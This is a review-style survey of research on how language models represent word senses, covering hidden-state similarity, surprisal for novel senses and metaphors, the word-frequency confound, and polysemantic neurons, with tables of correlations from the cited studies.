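Scott and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier result from *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024). *Lost in Disambiguation* gave three models 236 pairs of English sentences, each pair sharing a word, and asked how similar the word's two uses were. It compared the models' answers with people's ratings and with the cosine similarity of the models' hidden states. The table gives the rank correlations, using hidden states from the last layer.

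| Model | Model's ratings and people's | Hidden states and people's ratings | Model's ratings and its hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

The models' answers agreed moderately with people's, but the models' hidden states matched neither set of answers. Cosine similarity is uninformative if all of a model's hidden states point in nearly the same direction. This may partly explain the mismatch in Gemma, where random pairs of tokens had an average similarity of 0.75 in the last layer. It is a less likely explanation for Mistral, where the average was only 0.14 but the hidden states matched people's ratings no better than Gemma's did.

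Scott and colleagues propose that late hidden states become more similar while predictions diverge. This can't be the whole explanation, because a rank correlation depends on the order of the pairs, which could stay the same even if all the distances shrank.

The way Capone and colleagues obtained the hidden states suggests another explanation. To give each model the full context, the researchers had it repeat both sentences before answering, and took the hidden states from the repetition. But the model was then copying, so the next word was already fixed. If the original contains "the bank of the river", the hidden state at the repeated "bank" has to lead to "of". The last layer may therefore contain more about the next word to copy than about the sense of "bank". Running the same analysis on middle layers would help test both explanations.

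Other studies have found closer links between hidden states and behaviour. In two Qwen models, Xie and colleagues found that the similarity between a homonym's two hidden states helped to predict people's reaction times, most strongly in the later middle layers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of eliciting word similarities from eight models, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Choices between given options matched the hidden states substantially better than free associations did. They studied similarities between different words, not senses of one word, but their results show that the match between hidden states and behaviour depends on how researchers question the model.

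### How the distinction develops during training

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, avoided the problem of late clues by using only nouns with the clue just before them, as in "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They tested the Pythia models, a family of left-to-right models with published copies saved at many points in training. For each of 504 sentence pairs, they calculated the cosine distance between the noun's hidden states in the two sentences. They then measured the share of variation in people's relatedness ratings that these distances explained (R²).

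Each noun appeared in two sentences per sense. Two are needed because changing the adjective changes the hidden state even if the sense stays the same. A model scores well only if its hidden states for two uses of "lamb" as meat are closer together than those for a use as meat and a use as an animal. But adjectives that go with the same sense also tend to share a topic, so topic could still contribute to the score.

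The smallest model, with 14 million parameters, reached an R² of 0.15 by the end of training. The 410-million model reached 0.524 and the 6.9-billion model 0.598, close to the human benchmark of 0.64. In the 410-million model, the last layer performed best. Late hidden states are therefore not always a poor guide to a word's sense, and the near-zero correlations that Capone and colleagues found may be due in large part to their method.

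Performance rose sharply around training steps 1,000 and 2,000 (about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, the smallest model was close to its final score. Larger models kept improving well after that.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the network responsible. A transformer computes attention with several units, called heads, which each assign their own weights to the words available to them. In the smallest model, two heads in the third layer began to give more weight to the adjective about when the scores rose. One of them gave it an average weight of 0.76.

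A head that always attends to the previous word would do the same, so Rivière and Trott inserted filler words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head with the weight of 0.76 now attended mainly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Neither head consistently attended to the clue when it was a verb or another noun. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue in all of these cases.

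The two heads in the small model affect its performance, as an ablation test showed. The researchers disabled the part of each head that determines where it attends, and the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original score than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the difference was tiny, and there was none in the last layer, probably because other heads can do the same work.

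These experiments measured hidden states, so they do not show how the heads affect the next word. The heads may also link any noun to its adjective, not just an ambiguous one, in which case they would treat "marinated pork" the same way as "marinated lamb". Rivière and Trott suggest making this comparison next.

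## How surprising models find new senses of familiar words

Dictionaries list most of the senses tested so far, so these senses probably appeared many times in the models' training data. People can also understand senses that are new to them. Someone who hears "the knee of the chair" for the first time can guess that it is a bent part of the frame, because chairs already have legs, arms and backs. A model whose predictions allow for such extensions must have learned something more general than a list of uses.

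### Sense extensions that follow a pattern

In 1974, the linguist Juri Apresjan defined a word with two senses as regularly polysemous if at least one other word has two senses that differ in exactly the same way. For example, "chicken" and "salmon" can each mean an animal or its meat. This is metonymy, which links things that go together in the world. Regular polysemy can also come from metaphor, which links things that resemble each other, as when "leg" and "head" each mean a part of the body or a part of an object, such as a table or a hammer. Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025) give "star" as an irregular case in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, because as far as they know, no other English word means both a celestial body and a famous person.

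Patterns also differ in how regular they are. If N₁ words have the basic sense, and N₁₂ of those words also have the extended sense, the rate at which words follow the pattern is

R = N₁₂ / N₁.

The count N₁₂ is a second measure of regularity, and both measures have versions that give more weight to frequent words. The table shows the rates for seven metaphorical patterns, calculated from WordNet, and a new sense that follows each pattern.

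| Pattern | Rate | New sense |
|---|---|---|
| Physical property to psychological property | 21.1% | the density of the project |
| Natural event to happening | 8.2% | a huge tornado of claps |
| Body part to object part | 5.5% | the knee of the chair |
| Animal to person | 2.7% | a cruel spider (a chess player) |
| Animal to artefact | 0.4% | the porcupine of the brush |
| Person to animal | 0.3% | protecting the doctor from extinction |
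| Artefact to message | 0.2% | a mean spear slipped through her lips |

### Comparing surprisal with people's ratings

Temerko and colleagues gave language models 190 English sentences from an earlier experiment with people. The sentences included five words with new senses for each pattern, 35 in all. Another 40 words had nonsensical uses that followed no pattern, such as "the curry of the controller", where a food word names part of an object. The last 40 had existing senses, such as the tongue of a shoe.

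In the original experiment, 32 students saw each sentence with a gap and then with the word filled in. They rated its plausibility from 0 ("no sense at all") to 100 ("completely acceptable"). The averages were 72 for existing senses, 35 for new ones and 16 for nonsensical ones.

Temerko and colleagues expected the opposite result, with the least acceptable words having the highest surprisal. They report surprisal for groups of sentences, so the probabilities in this example are invented.

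| Sentence | Type of use | Probability of the word | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can see the *knee* of the chair getting damaged | new, fairly regular | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| A mean *spear* slipped through her lips in an angry tone | new, weakly regular | 1 in 16,000 | 14.0 bits |
| My brother painted the *curry* of the controller in blue | nonsensical | 1 in 250,000 | 17.9 bits |

All three uses are unusual, but "knee" is one of many body-part words that also name parts of objects. Very few words for artefacts also name messages, although "rubbish" is one. "Curry" fits no such pattern. A model that had learned these patterns and how common they are would tend to produce this order.

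The researchers used masked models and two left-to-right Llama models. They chose masked models because the people in the original experiment had also seen both sides of the gap before rating the word. The table gives the rank correlation between surprisal and ratings. For masked models, it shows the correlation from the best of three ways to calculate surprisal.

| Model | Parameters | Correlation |
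|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 355 million | −0.78 |
| BERT Large | 330 million | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | −0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | −0.65 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large (multilingual) | 560 million | −0.63 |
| Multilingual BERT | 179 million | −0.47 |

These correlations cover all three types of use, so the difference between existing senses and nonsense may explain much of their strength. The comparison between new and nonsensical uses is more relevant. RoBERTa Large and Llama 3.1, the two models the researchers examined in detail, both assigned significantly lower surprisal to new senses than to nonsensical uses.

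Regularity also mattered among the new senses. People's ratings differed significantly between patterns of low, medium and high regularity. The two models' surprisal distinguished low regularity from the other two levels, but not medium from high. The rate R correlated at 0.53 with people's ratings and at −0.43 with each model's surprisal. The count N₁₂ correlated more weakly, at 0.28 for people, −0.36 for RoBERTa and −0.26 for Llama. The proportion of words that follow a pattern therefore seems to matter more than their number.

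Temerko and colleagues also tested embedding similarity, which compares the target word's hidden state with the average hidden state of the sentence. They expected more acceptable words to fit their sentences better, but the results depended heavily on the layer and the method. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the correlation with ratings was −0.58 in layer 9 with plain cosine similarity, and 0.56 in layer 4 after the researchers rescaled the vectors. Llama 3.1 reached 0.66 in one early layer, as strong as its result for surprisal, but nobody could have known in advance which layer and method to use.

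### What the new senses rule out

New senses, like novel metaphors, are a strict test because a model can't have memorised a use that has never occurred. RoBERTa dates from 2019, five years before the English experiment appeared, so it can't have seen the test sentences.

Some of these uses may not be new, however. Furniture makers, for example, already call the upper bend of a curved chair leg its knee. A use missing from dictionaries may still occur in a large collection of web text, and the researchers did not search the training data. Even so, probably few of the 35 words appeared there often in their new senses.

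Word frequency is another possible explanation, since models tend to give rare words high surprisal. (Researchers also use surprisal to measure how novel a metaphor is, and frequency is a concern there too.) The original experiment matched the new and nonsensical words as groups for frequency and length, so neither should explain the difference between them. Temerko and colleagues also measured the correlations with frequency, which were −0.21 for RoBERTa's surprisal and 0.04 for people's ratings. They have not yet run a regression that separates the influences, but the published correlations allow a rough check. If A is acceptability, S is surprisal and F is frequency, the correlation between A and S with frequency held constant is

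r(A,S | F) = ( r(A,S) − r(A,F) · r(S,F) ) / √( (1 − r(A,F)²)(1 − r(S,F)²) )
≈ ( −0.78 + 0.01 ) / 0.98 ≈ −0.79.

The result is approximate because it mixes two kinds of correlation, but frequency clearly can't account for much of the relation. The same calculation for word length gives −0.78.

Similarity between nouns is harder to rule out. "Leg" is common before "of the chair", so a model could give "knee" a fairly high probability there because it is close to "leg" in meaning, without having learned a pattern that covers body parts in general. The embedding test compared each word with its sentence, not with other words that fit the gap, so it does not rule this out. A better test would include body parts such as "spleen", which has little in common with "leg", "arm" or "back". If "the spleen of the chair" still had lower surprisal than the same sentence with a matched food word, the model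 would probably have learned something about body parts as a class.

The evidence on regularity is also weaker than one might expect from the number of sentences, because there are only seven patterns and so only seven values of the rate R. The most regular pattern is also the only one whose basic sense is abstract. In the original experiment, people seemed to accept even nonsensical uses more readily when the words were abstract. "The density of the project" may therefore be acceptable because "density" is abstract, rather than because so many words for physical properties have psychological senses.

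The Llama models often reach the target word before the words that reveal its new sense. At "knee", Llama has processed only "We can see the", which fits an ordinary knee. Most of the paper's examples are like this, so Llama's surprisal at the target often can't reflect the new sense. The surprisal of the whole sentence includes the later words, and its correlation with ratings was −0.62 in Llama, but it also depends on how predictable all the other words are. The strongest evidence therefore comes from RoBERTa, which fills gaps in a text and so can use the words after the target.

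The result did not carry over to French, where no model's surprisal at the target word correlated significantly with people's ratings. The French sentences come from *Regular polysemy and novel word-sense identification*, a study in which new senses stood out less to people when the pattern was more regular. Temerko and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to the small number of sentences, 42, but a correlation as strong as the English one would normally be detectable in a sample that size. The French study had not collected ratings for all three types of use, so the easy contrast between existing senses and nonsense may have been missing. If so, the French result is a reason to be cautious about how much of the English correlation comes from new senses.

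Testing what the model predicts about such a knee requires looking at the probabilities of the words that follow, because even a low surprisal for "knee" would not show this. After "the knee of the chair", a model that tracks the new sense should give words about a joint or a bent leg a higher probability than it does after "the edge of the chair".

### Separate entries or regions of a space

The theory that people store each sense of a word as a separate entry has difficulty explaining new senses, since "knee" in "the knee of the chair" has no entry for that sense. *Semantic polysemy and psycholinguistics* (2021) defends a version of this theory in which the hearer works out which stored meaning the speaker has selected. It makes this claim about typical cases of polysemy, so people could still work out new uses in some other way. On the opposing view, the uses of a word are points in a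 continuous space, and a sense is just a region where many points lie close together. The new use of "knee" would be another point in that space.

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, collected evidence that similarity between senses is a matter of degree. They used 28 nouns such as "newspaper", which can mean an organisation ("The newspaper fired its editor in chief"), a physical object, or the information in it. People rated how similar the word's meaning was in two sentences. Others rated how acceptable it was to combine both uses in one sentence, such as one about a newspaper that fired its editor and got wet. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, with the cosine similarity of BERT Large's hidden states.

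| | Same sense | Related senses | Unrelated senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Acceptability of the combined sentence | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| BERT Large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

Related senses fell between the other two groups on every measure. They also differed among themselves. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 23% of the comparisons between their similarity ratings were significant. BERT's similarities correlated with people's at 0.69, compared with 0.21 in an earlier study that used a smaller BERT model. Haber and Poesio give several reasons for the increase, including that they had added unrelated senses, which are easier to tell apart.

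The main objection is that graded ratings don't require graded senses. A person with separate entries for the newspaper as a company and as an object could still judge the two to be closely related, and a slider encourages such judgements. An average of 0.73 could also arise if most people treated two uses as the same and a few treated them as different. The study used nouns with regular metonymic senses, so its results may not apply to metaphors such as the mouth of a river.

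In *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, Trott and Bergen (2023) tested the theories with response times, which depend less on people's opinions about meaning. Participants read two sentences in a row that shared a word, and decided as quickly as possible whether each made sense. For example, "They liked the marinated lamb" might come before a sentence about a roasted lamb or a friendly one. Trott and Bergen used two dictionaries to determine whether the uses belonged to the same sense, and BERT's hidden states to measure the distance between them.

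If people have only separate entries, their responses should depend on the dictionary boundary, with no further effect of distance. If meaning is purely continuous, only distance should matter. In the first experiment, with 180 participants, people judged the second sentence correctly 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same and 79.9% when it changed. Correct responses took an average of 1,068 milliseconds for the same sense and 1,159 for a different one. The boundary and the distance each helped predict response times after controlling for the other, but only the boundary helped predict accuracy. A second experiment with 187 people confirmed these results. Greater distance went with slower responses even within a single sense. Trott and Bergen therefore favour a hybrid theory, in which people have a continuous space of meanings but sense categories bring some uses closer together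 and move others further apart.

They illustrated the idea with a simple adjustment to BERT's distances. If d is the distance between two uses, then

d′ = d − 0.4 if the uses share a sense, and d′ = d + 0.4 if they do not.

This strengthened the correlation with people's relatedness ratings from −0.58 to −0.76. The best adjustment that used only the distances, without the dictionary, reached −0.62.

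But BERT's space may be a poor copy of the human one. If it measures the true distance with error, a dictionary boundary will improve the predictions even if people have no sense categories, because uses in different senses also tend to be further apart. Trott and Bergen replied by trying two other language models, surprisal, and a measure of similarity in perception and action, and the boundary still had an effect in each case. These checks weaken the objection, but they can't rule out that a better continuous space would explain the effect.

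A later result by Rivière and Trott strengthens the objection. On a similar set of sentences, distances in the largest Pythia model they tested explained about 60% of the variation in relatedness ratings without a dictionary, compared with about 58% (0.76²) for BERT's adjusted distances. The continuous space of a better model may therefore contain much of what the boundary added to BERT. However, this comparison covers ratings, not response times, and Trott and Bergen found that a larger BERT predicted ratings better but response times worse.

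### A theory of meaning in the transformer itself

Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, approaches the question from philosophy. Contextualists hold that context can change what any word contributes to a sentence. For example, "The leaves are green" may be true or false of brown leaves that someone has painted green, depending on why the speaker mentions them. Their opponents, the minimalists, argue that sentences still have a basic meaning that does not depend on the speaker's purpose.

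Grindrod argues that transformers embody a theory that combines parts of both views. A word's starting vector is its standing meaning, but attention can change that vector without any built-in limit, so context shapes practically every use. The theory also combines two accounts of polysemy, because each word has a single core meaning but its uses spread through a continuous space.

The starting vectors carry information about meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "cattle", "cow" and "bike". Homonyms such as "rock" are more awkward. Its neighbours include "stone", "boulder", "pop" and "punk", so its starting vector seems to lie between geology and music. Grindrod acknowledges that treating unrelated senses as versions of one core meaning is counterintuitive. The title of Wilson and Marantz (2022), *Contextual Embeddings Can Distinguish Homonymy from Polysemy in a Human-Like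 Way*, indicates that the distinction between homonymy and polysemy can appear once context has changed the vectors, but that doesn't give "rock" a plausible core meaning at the start.

A more serious objection is that Grindrod's theory fits left-to-right models less well than masked models such as BERT. Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret sentences, and that the interpretation of each word is its vector after attention has changed it. This is a reasonable starting point for masked models, but a left-to-right model's vector at a word can't reflect the words that follow. Haber and Poesio had to exclude GPT-2 from their analysis because their sentences began with "The" and the target noun, so GPT-2 had the same hidden state at "newspaper" whether the newspaper fired someone or got wet. If such a model distinguishes the two senses, it must do so at later words, and the vector at "newspaper"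 can't be the word's meaning in that sentence. Grindrod could reply that the interpretation is spread over several positions, but the theory would then need to explain how those positions together give the meaning of one word.

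## Metaphor novelty, surprisal and word frequency

If a model's predictions depend on word senses, a novel metaphor such as "a refrigerated apology" should have higher surprisal than a conventional one such as "a cold reply". The novel metaphor should still have lower surprisal than nonsense, as new senses that follow a regular pattern do.

An early test used the masked model BERT. Pedinotti, Di Palma and colleagues (2021), in *A howling success or a working sea?*, collected 47 conventional metaphors and 53 creative ones, and matched each with a literal and a nonsensical sentence. "I could almost taste victory", for example, went with "I can taste ginger in this cake" and "I could almost wash victory". A masked model does not directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so the researchers hid one token at a time and added up the log probabilities:

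score(W) = Σ_t log p(w_t | all the other tokens in W).

The table compares the average scores from BERT Base with people's ratings of how meaningful the sentences were, from 1 to 7.

| | Literal | Conventional metaphor | Creative metaphor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings | 5.45 | 4.86 | 3.69 | 2.70 |
| BERT Base | −3.01 | −3.62 | −4.10 | −4.96 |

BERT's scores follow the same order as the ratings. The difference between creative metaphors and nonsense was statistically significant, but the difference between conventional and creative metaphors was not. The study therefore did not settle whether models assign lower probabilities to creative metaphors than to conventional ones.

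### Four sets of metaphors

Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, revisited that comparison with far more data. Two of their four datasets come from the VU Amsterdam Metaphor Corpus, a collection of fiction, news, academic prose and conversation in which annotators marked the metaphorical words. The corpus contains 15,155 metaphorical nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Many, such as "get" in "get the necessary work done", are so familiar that few readers would notice the metaphor.

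The two corpus datasets define novelty differently. One uses ratings from *Weeding out Conventionalized Metaphors* (Do Dinh, Wieland and Gurevych, 2018), for which crowdworkers saw four metaphors at a time, in context, and picked the most novel and the most conventional. In the example from their instructions, "Some books have to be tasted" is the most novel and "She gave him that idea" the most conventional. The researchers converted the workers' choices into scores from −1 to +1. The 353 metaphors that score at least 0.5 count as novel. The other dataset counts a metaphor as novel if dictionaries lack the meaning it has in the sentence, which is true of 409 metaphors.

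The remaining datasets consist of sentences written for the purpose. *Comprehending conventional and novel metaphors* (Lai, Curran and Menn, 2009) uses each of 104 words to end several sentences. Those ending in "attacked" include a conventional metaphor, "Every point in my argument was attacked", and a novel one, "Every second of our time was attacked". Momen and colleagues also had GPT-4o write ten conventional and ten novel metaphors for each of ten words. For "anchor", one conventional metaphor describes a family as someone's "emotional anchor", and one novel metaphor describes the smell of coffee as "an anchor to mornings that no longer came".

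### Measuring the surprisal of a metaphorical word

The researchers tested 16 left-to-right models from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, six of which had been further trained to follow instructions. They recorded the surprisal of the metaphorical word in each sentence, summing over its tokens if the tokenizer had split it.

This measure misses any clue that comes after the word, such as "water" in "The arrested water shone and danced". Momen and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which they call cloze surprisal. The prompt gives the sentence with a row of dashes in place of the metaphorical word, followed by the complete sentence. They measured the word's surprisal in the complete sentence, after the model had already processed the surrounding words in the dashed version.

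Surprisal had a rank correlation of between 0.29 and 0.42 with the crowdworkers' novelty ratings for the ten models without instruction training. The smallest GPT-2 model had the highest correlation, which rose to 0.50 with cloze surprisal. The researchers call these correlations moderate.

The improvement from cloze surprisal may not come from a better use of context. More context should make a word easier to predict on average, but in many of the published examples the surprisal went up. In "This was conveniently encapsulated in the first try", the smallest GPT-2 model's surprisal for "encapsulated" rose from 7.9 to 14.5 nats, which makes the word about 750 times less probable. One possible reason is that the model gave a high probability to repeating the dashes from the first version of the sentence. Any word would then have a high surprisal, especially a rare one. This would also fit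 the results for the constructed sentences, where cloze surprisal made every GPT-2 model worse at separating novel from conventional metaphors. Nobody has tested this explanation, and cloze surprisal helped the larger Llama and Qwen models on both kinds of data.

### Opposite effects of model size

Three of the datasets have only two labels, novel and conventional, so the researchers also used a measure that works for all four, the AUC (area under the ROC curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen novel metaphor has higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows how the AUC changed from the smallest to the largest model in each family, using ordinary surprisal and models without instruction training.

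| Family | Corpus, ratings | Corpus, dictionaries | Lai and colleagues' sentences | GPT-4o's sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% → 78.3% | 79.1% → 76.9% | 63.8% → 70.7% | 75.6% → 79.4% |
| Llama 3 | 76.6% → 74.4% | 74.0% → 71.6% | 72.5% → 74.2% | 75.4% → 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 79.9% → 73.5% | 77.1% → 71.5% | 68.7% → 75.2% | 69.1% → 76.8% |

In every model family, larger models did worse on the corpus and better on the constructed sentences, except that the second-largest GPT-2 model did best on GPT-4o's sentences. Instruction training usually lowered the scores, though it raised the Llama models' scores on the corpus.

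Momen and colleagues explain the split by word frequency. In the corpus, novel and conventional metaphors use different words, and those in novel metaphors tend to be rarer. Do Dinh and colleagues had already found a rank correlation of −0.60 between a word's frequency in Wikipedia and its average novelty score. The constructed datasets use the same words in both kinds of metaphor, so frequency can't distinguish the two.

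To explain why size matters, they draw on research into reading times. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size, Training Data*, compared surprisal from four families of models with the time people spent reading each word of a text. Surprisal from larger models predicted these times less well, especially for the rarest fifth of the words. Larger models use the context to predict rare words much more accurately than people seem to, so a rare word has very high surprisal in a small model but often not in a large one. If people's novelty ratings partly follow the rarity of words, the small model will match them better.

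### Why a rare word looks like a fresh metaphor

Word frequency is a possible confound because it may affect both metaphor novelty and surprisal, making them rise and fall together. A rare word has high surprisal in almost any sentence, so its high surprisal in a metaphor need not reflect an unusual sense.

The numbers in the following example are invented. "Her remark was sharp" is a conventional metaphor, and "Her remark was serrated" is a novel one. One model predicts each word only from its overall frequency, while the other uses the context.

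| Model | Word | Surprisal after "The knife was" | Surprisal after "Her remark was" | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counter | sharp | 12 bits | 12 bits | 0 bits |
| Word counter | serrated | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Context model | sharp | 4 bits | 6 bits | 2 bits |
| Context model | serrated | 8 bits | 18 bits | 10 bits |

In a test that compares only the metaphors, both models would assign higher surprisal to the novel one, so the word-counting model would pass without any information about senses.

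The solution is to compare the same word in a literal and a metaphorical sentence. The surprisal of a word w in a context c has two parts:

S(w | c) = −log p(w) − log( p(w | c) / p(w) ).

The first part depends only on how frequent the word is, and the second on how much the context changes its probability. Subtracting the surprisal in the literal sentence from that in the metaphorical one cancels the first part:

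S(w | metaphorical) − S(w | literal) = log( p(w | literal) / p(w | metaphorical) ).

The last column of the table shows this difference. It is zero for both words in the word counter, and much larger for "serrated" than for "sharp" in the context model.

Lai and colleagues designed their sentences to avoid this problem. They had criticised an earlier experiment in which a face was contorted by an angry "frown", "cloud" or "map", because the three words differ in frequency as well as in how they fit the sentence. In their own sentences, "attacked" also ends a literal sentence about soldiers and a nonsensical one about drops of rain.

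### Frequency compared with surprisal

Momen and Zarrieß (2026), two members of the same research group, then measured the confound directly in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*. They calculated surprisal for the 15,155 metaphors that crowdworkers had rated, using eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and share the same training data. They estimated the frequency of each metaphorical word both from general collections of English and from Pythia's training data. The table uses the negative logarithm of frequency, called rarity here, which, like surprisal, is higher for rarer words.

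| Predictor | Rank correlation with novelty | AUC | Rank correlation with rarity in general English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity in general English | 0.66 | 90.4% | – |
| Rarity in the training data | 0.63 | 89.9% | – |
| Surprisal, Pythia 70M | 0.45 | 83.2% | 0.57 |
| Surprisal, Pythia 1B | 0.36 | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| Surprisal, Pythia 12B | 0.31 | 75.2% | 0.40 |

A word's rarity predicted metaphor novelty better than surprisal from any of the models, even though rarity doesn't depend on the sentence the word appears in. Surprisal from larger models again predicted novelty less well and was also less closely related to rarity, as the frequency explanation predicts.

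Momen and Zarrieß do not report how much surprisal adds once frequency is known, but their figures allow the same rough check as for the new senses of familiar words. With rarity in general English held constant, the correlation for the smallest model is

r(novelty, surprisal | rarity)
≈ ( 0.453 − 0.664 · 0.572 ) / √( (1 − 0.664²)(1 − 0.572²) ) ≈ 0.12.

The correlation with novelty falls from 0.31 to 0.07 for the largest model and from 0.45 to 0.12 for the model it is compared with. The difference between the two models also shrinks, from 0.14 to 0.05.

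### The peak early in training

Momen and Zarrieß also tested 154 checkpoints of the smallest model, which are copies saved during training. Its surprisal matched the novelty ratings best after 128 of 143,000 steps, or less than 0.1% of its training data. The last column is again an estimate from the published correlations.

| Training step | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, rarity held constant |
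|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 512 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 143,000 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

At step 128, the model's surprisal mostly reflected word frequency. It had a correlation of 0.89 with rarity in general English and 0.95 with rarity in the data the model had processed so far. As the model learned to use context, its surprisal became less correlated with frequency, and therefore with the ratings. With rarity held constant, the correlation between surprisal and the ratings does not peak at step 128.

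Other models go through the same stage. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from two non-transformer architectures. In every model, predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, and then of longer ones. The predictions of larger models moved further away from single-word frequencies. Momen and Zarrieß analysed checkpoints of only one Pythia model, but given these results, the larger ones would probably show a similar early peak.

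After a single training step, the model had learned almost nothing, yet its AUC was 79.9%, higher than the 75.2% of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. Oh and colleagues' work on reading times suggests that this happens because tokenizers split rare words into more pieces. A word's surprisal is the sum over its pieces, so rare words have higher surprisal even in an untrained model. An AUC of 80% on these ratings is therefore not evidence that a model distinguishes novel metaphors from conventional ones.

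### What remains of the correlation

The second study removes most of the support that the corpus ratings seemed to give, but it does not show that the models are insensitive to novelty in the corpus. Pythia's surprisal can't reflect clues that come after the metaphorical word, so the remaining correlation of about 0.1 may understate how well the models can detect novelty from the whole sentence.

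Holding frequency constant may also remove part of what makes a metaphor novel because, as Do Dinh and colleagues point out, common words have had more opportunity to acquire conventional metaphorical senses. But their instructions described novel metaphors as ones "usually not used in everyday language", and crowdworkers may have applied this to the word itself, so the ratings can't separate an unusual sense from an unusual word. For example, the metaphor "encapsulated" is unremarkable in a report of a rugby match, but it scored 0.5, just enough to count as novel.

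The results on constructed sentences still stand, because Momen and Zarrieß did not retest them and word frequency does not confound them. Lai and colleagues' sentences use the same 104 words in both groups, so word frequency alone would score 50%, while the models scored 64% to 75%. These scores may understate how well surprisal separates the groups. The AUC compares each novel metaphor with all the conventional ones, including those with other words, so differences in frequency add noise. Comparing each word only with itself would avoid this. In one pair, the smallest GPT-2 model gave "sank" a surprisal of 4.4 nats after "Upon hearing the news my spirits" and 10.3 nats after "Upon having the data my prediction", which makes the word about 370 times less probable in the novel metaphor.

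The noise could also explain part of the improvement with model size on these sentences. Surprisal in larger models depends less on frequency, so less noise hides the difference between the two kinds of metaphor. GPT-4o's sentences are weaker evidence overall, since they cover only ten words, the novel ones are longer on average, and no person checked how novel they were.

The higher surprisal of "sank" may have nothing to do with its sense. "My spirits sank" is a familiar phrase and "my prediction sank" is not, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would produce the same difference. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models assigned to words. Literal sentences could serve as a control. "The piano sank" is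 less common than "The ship sank", but "sank" has the same sense in both. If unusual literal combinations raised surprisal as much as novel metaphors do, the increase would reflect unfamiliar wording rather than a new sense.

The two sentences may also differ in how many words could plausibly come next. Bunescu and Uduehi (2022), in *Distribution-Based Measures of Surprise for Creative Language*, argue that an improbable word is not surprising if every alternative is improbable too, just as no particular hand of cards is surprising in a fair deal. One of the measures they tested subtracts the entropy H, the average surprisal of all the words that could come next:

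surprise(w | c) = S(w | c) − H(c).

In one set of experiments on humour and metaphor, plain surprisal predicted creative uses at least as well as any other single measure tested, but a combination of measures predicted them best.

High surprisal also does not distinguish a novel metaphor from nonsense, and neither do people's predictions. Lai and colleagues asked 146 people to complete their sentences with the first word that came to mind. People supplied the target word 9% of the time in literal sentences, 4% in conventional metaphors, 2% in novel metaphors and 1% in nonsensical sentences. "Attacked" is thus almost as unexpected in a novel metaphor ("Every second of our time was attacked") as in a nonsensical sentence ("Every drop of rain was attacked"). Yet other participants judged that the novel metaphors made clearly more sense than the nonsensical sentences. Momen and colleagues left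 out the literal and nonsensical sentences, so their results do not show whether the models' surprisal separates novel metaphors from nonsense when the word stays the same.

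## Shared word form and shared meaning in a network's neurons

A word's surprisal depends heavily on its frequency, and the activity inside a network may likewise depend more on the word itself than on its sense. Researchers test this by looking at neurons, the units of the feed-forward network in each layer. This network transforms each token's vector after attention has added information from the context. Each neuron produces one number per token, called its activation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each.

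Many neurons are active for several apparently unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several of them. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, offer a simpler explanation for some cases. A neuron that is active for both financial banks and river banks may just be responding to the word "bank".

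### Four kinds of sentence pair

Ait Hou and Hwa compared sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither, to separate the influence of word form from that of meaning. The sentences in this table are invented.

| What the pair shares | First sentence | Second sentence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and sense | The *bank* approved her loan | He opened an account at the *bank* | O_both |
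| Word only | The *bank* approved her loan | They fished from the *bank* | O_word |
| Sense only | The *bank* approved her loan | The *lender* raised its rates | O_sense |
| Neither | The *bank* approved her loan | The *kettle* is boiling | O_neither |

The real sentences came from SemCor and covered 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses. For 251 of these words, SemCor also contained a suitable synonym. The researchers recorded the activations of each layer's neurons at the target word and measured overlap with cosine similarity. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, pairs that shared only a word overlapped more than pairs that shared only a sense.

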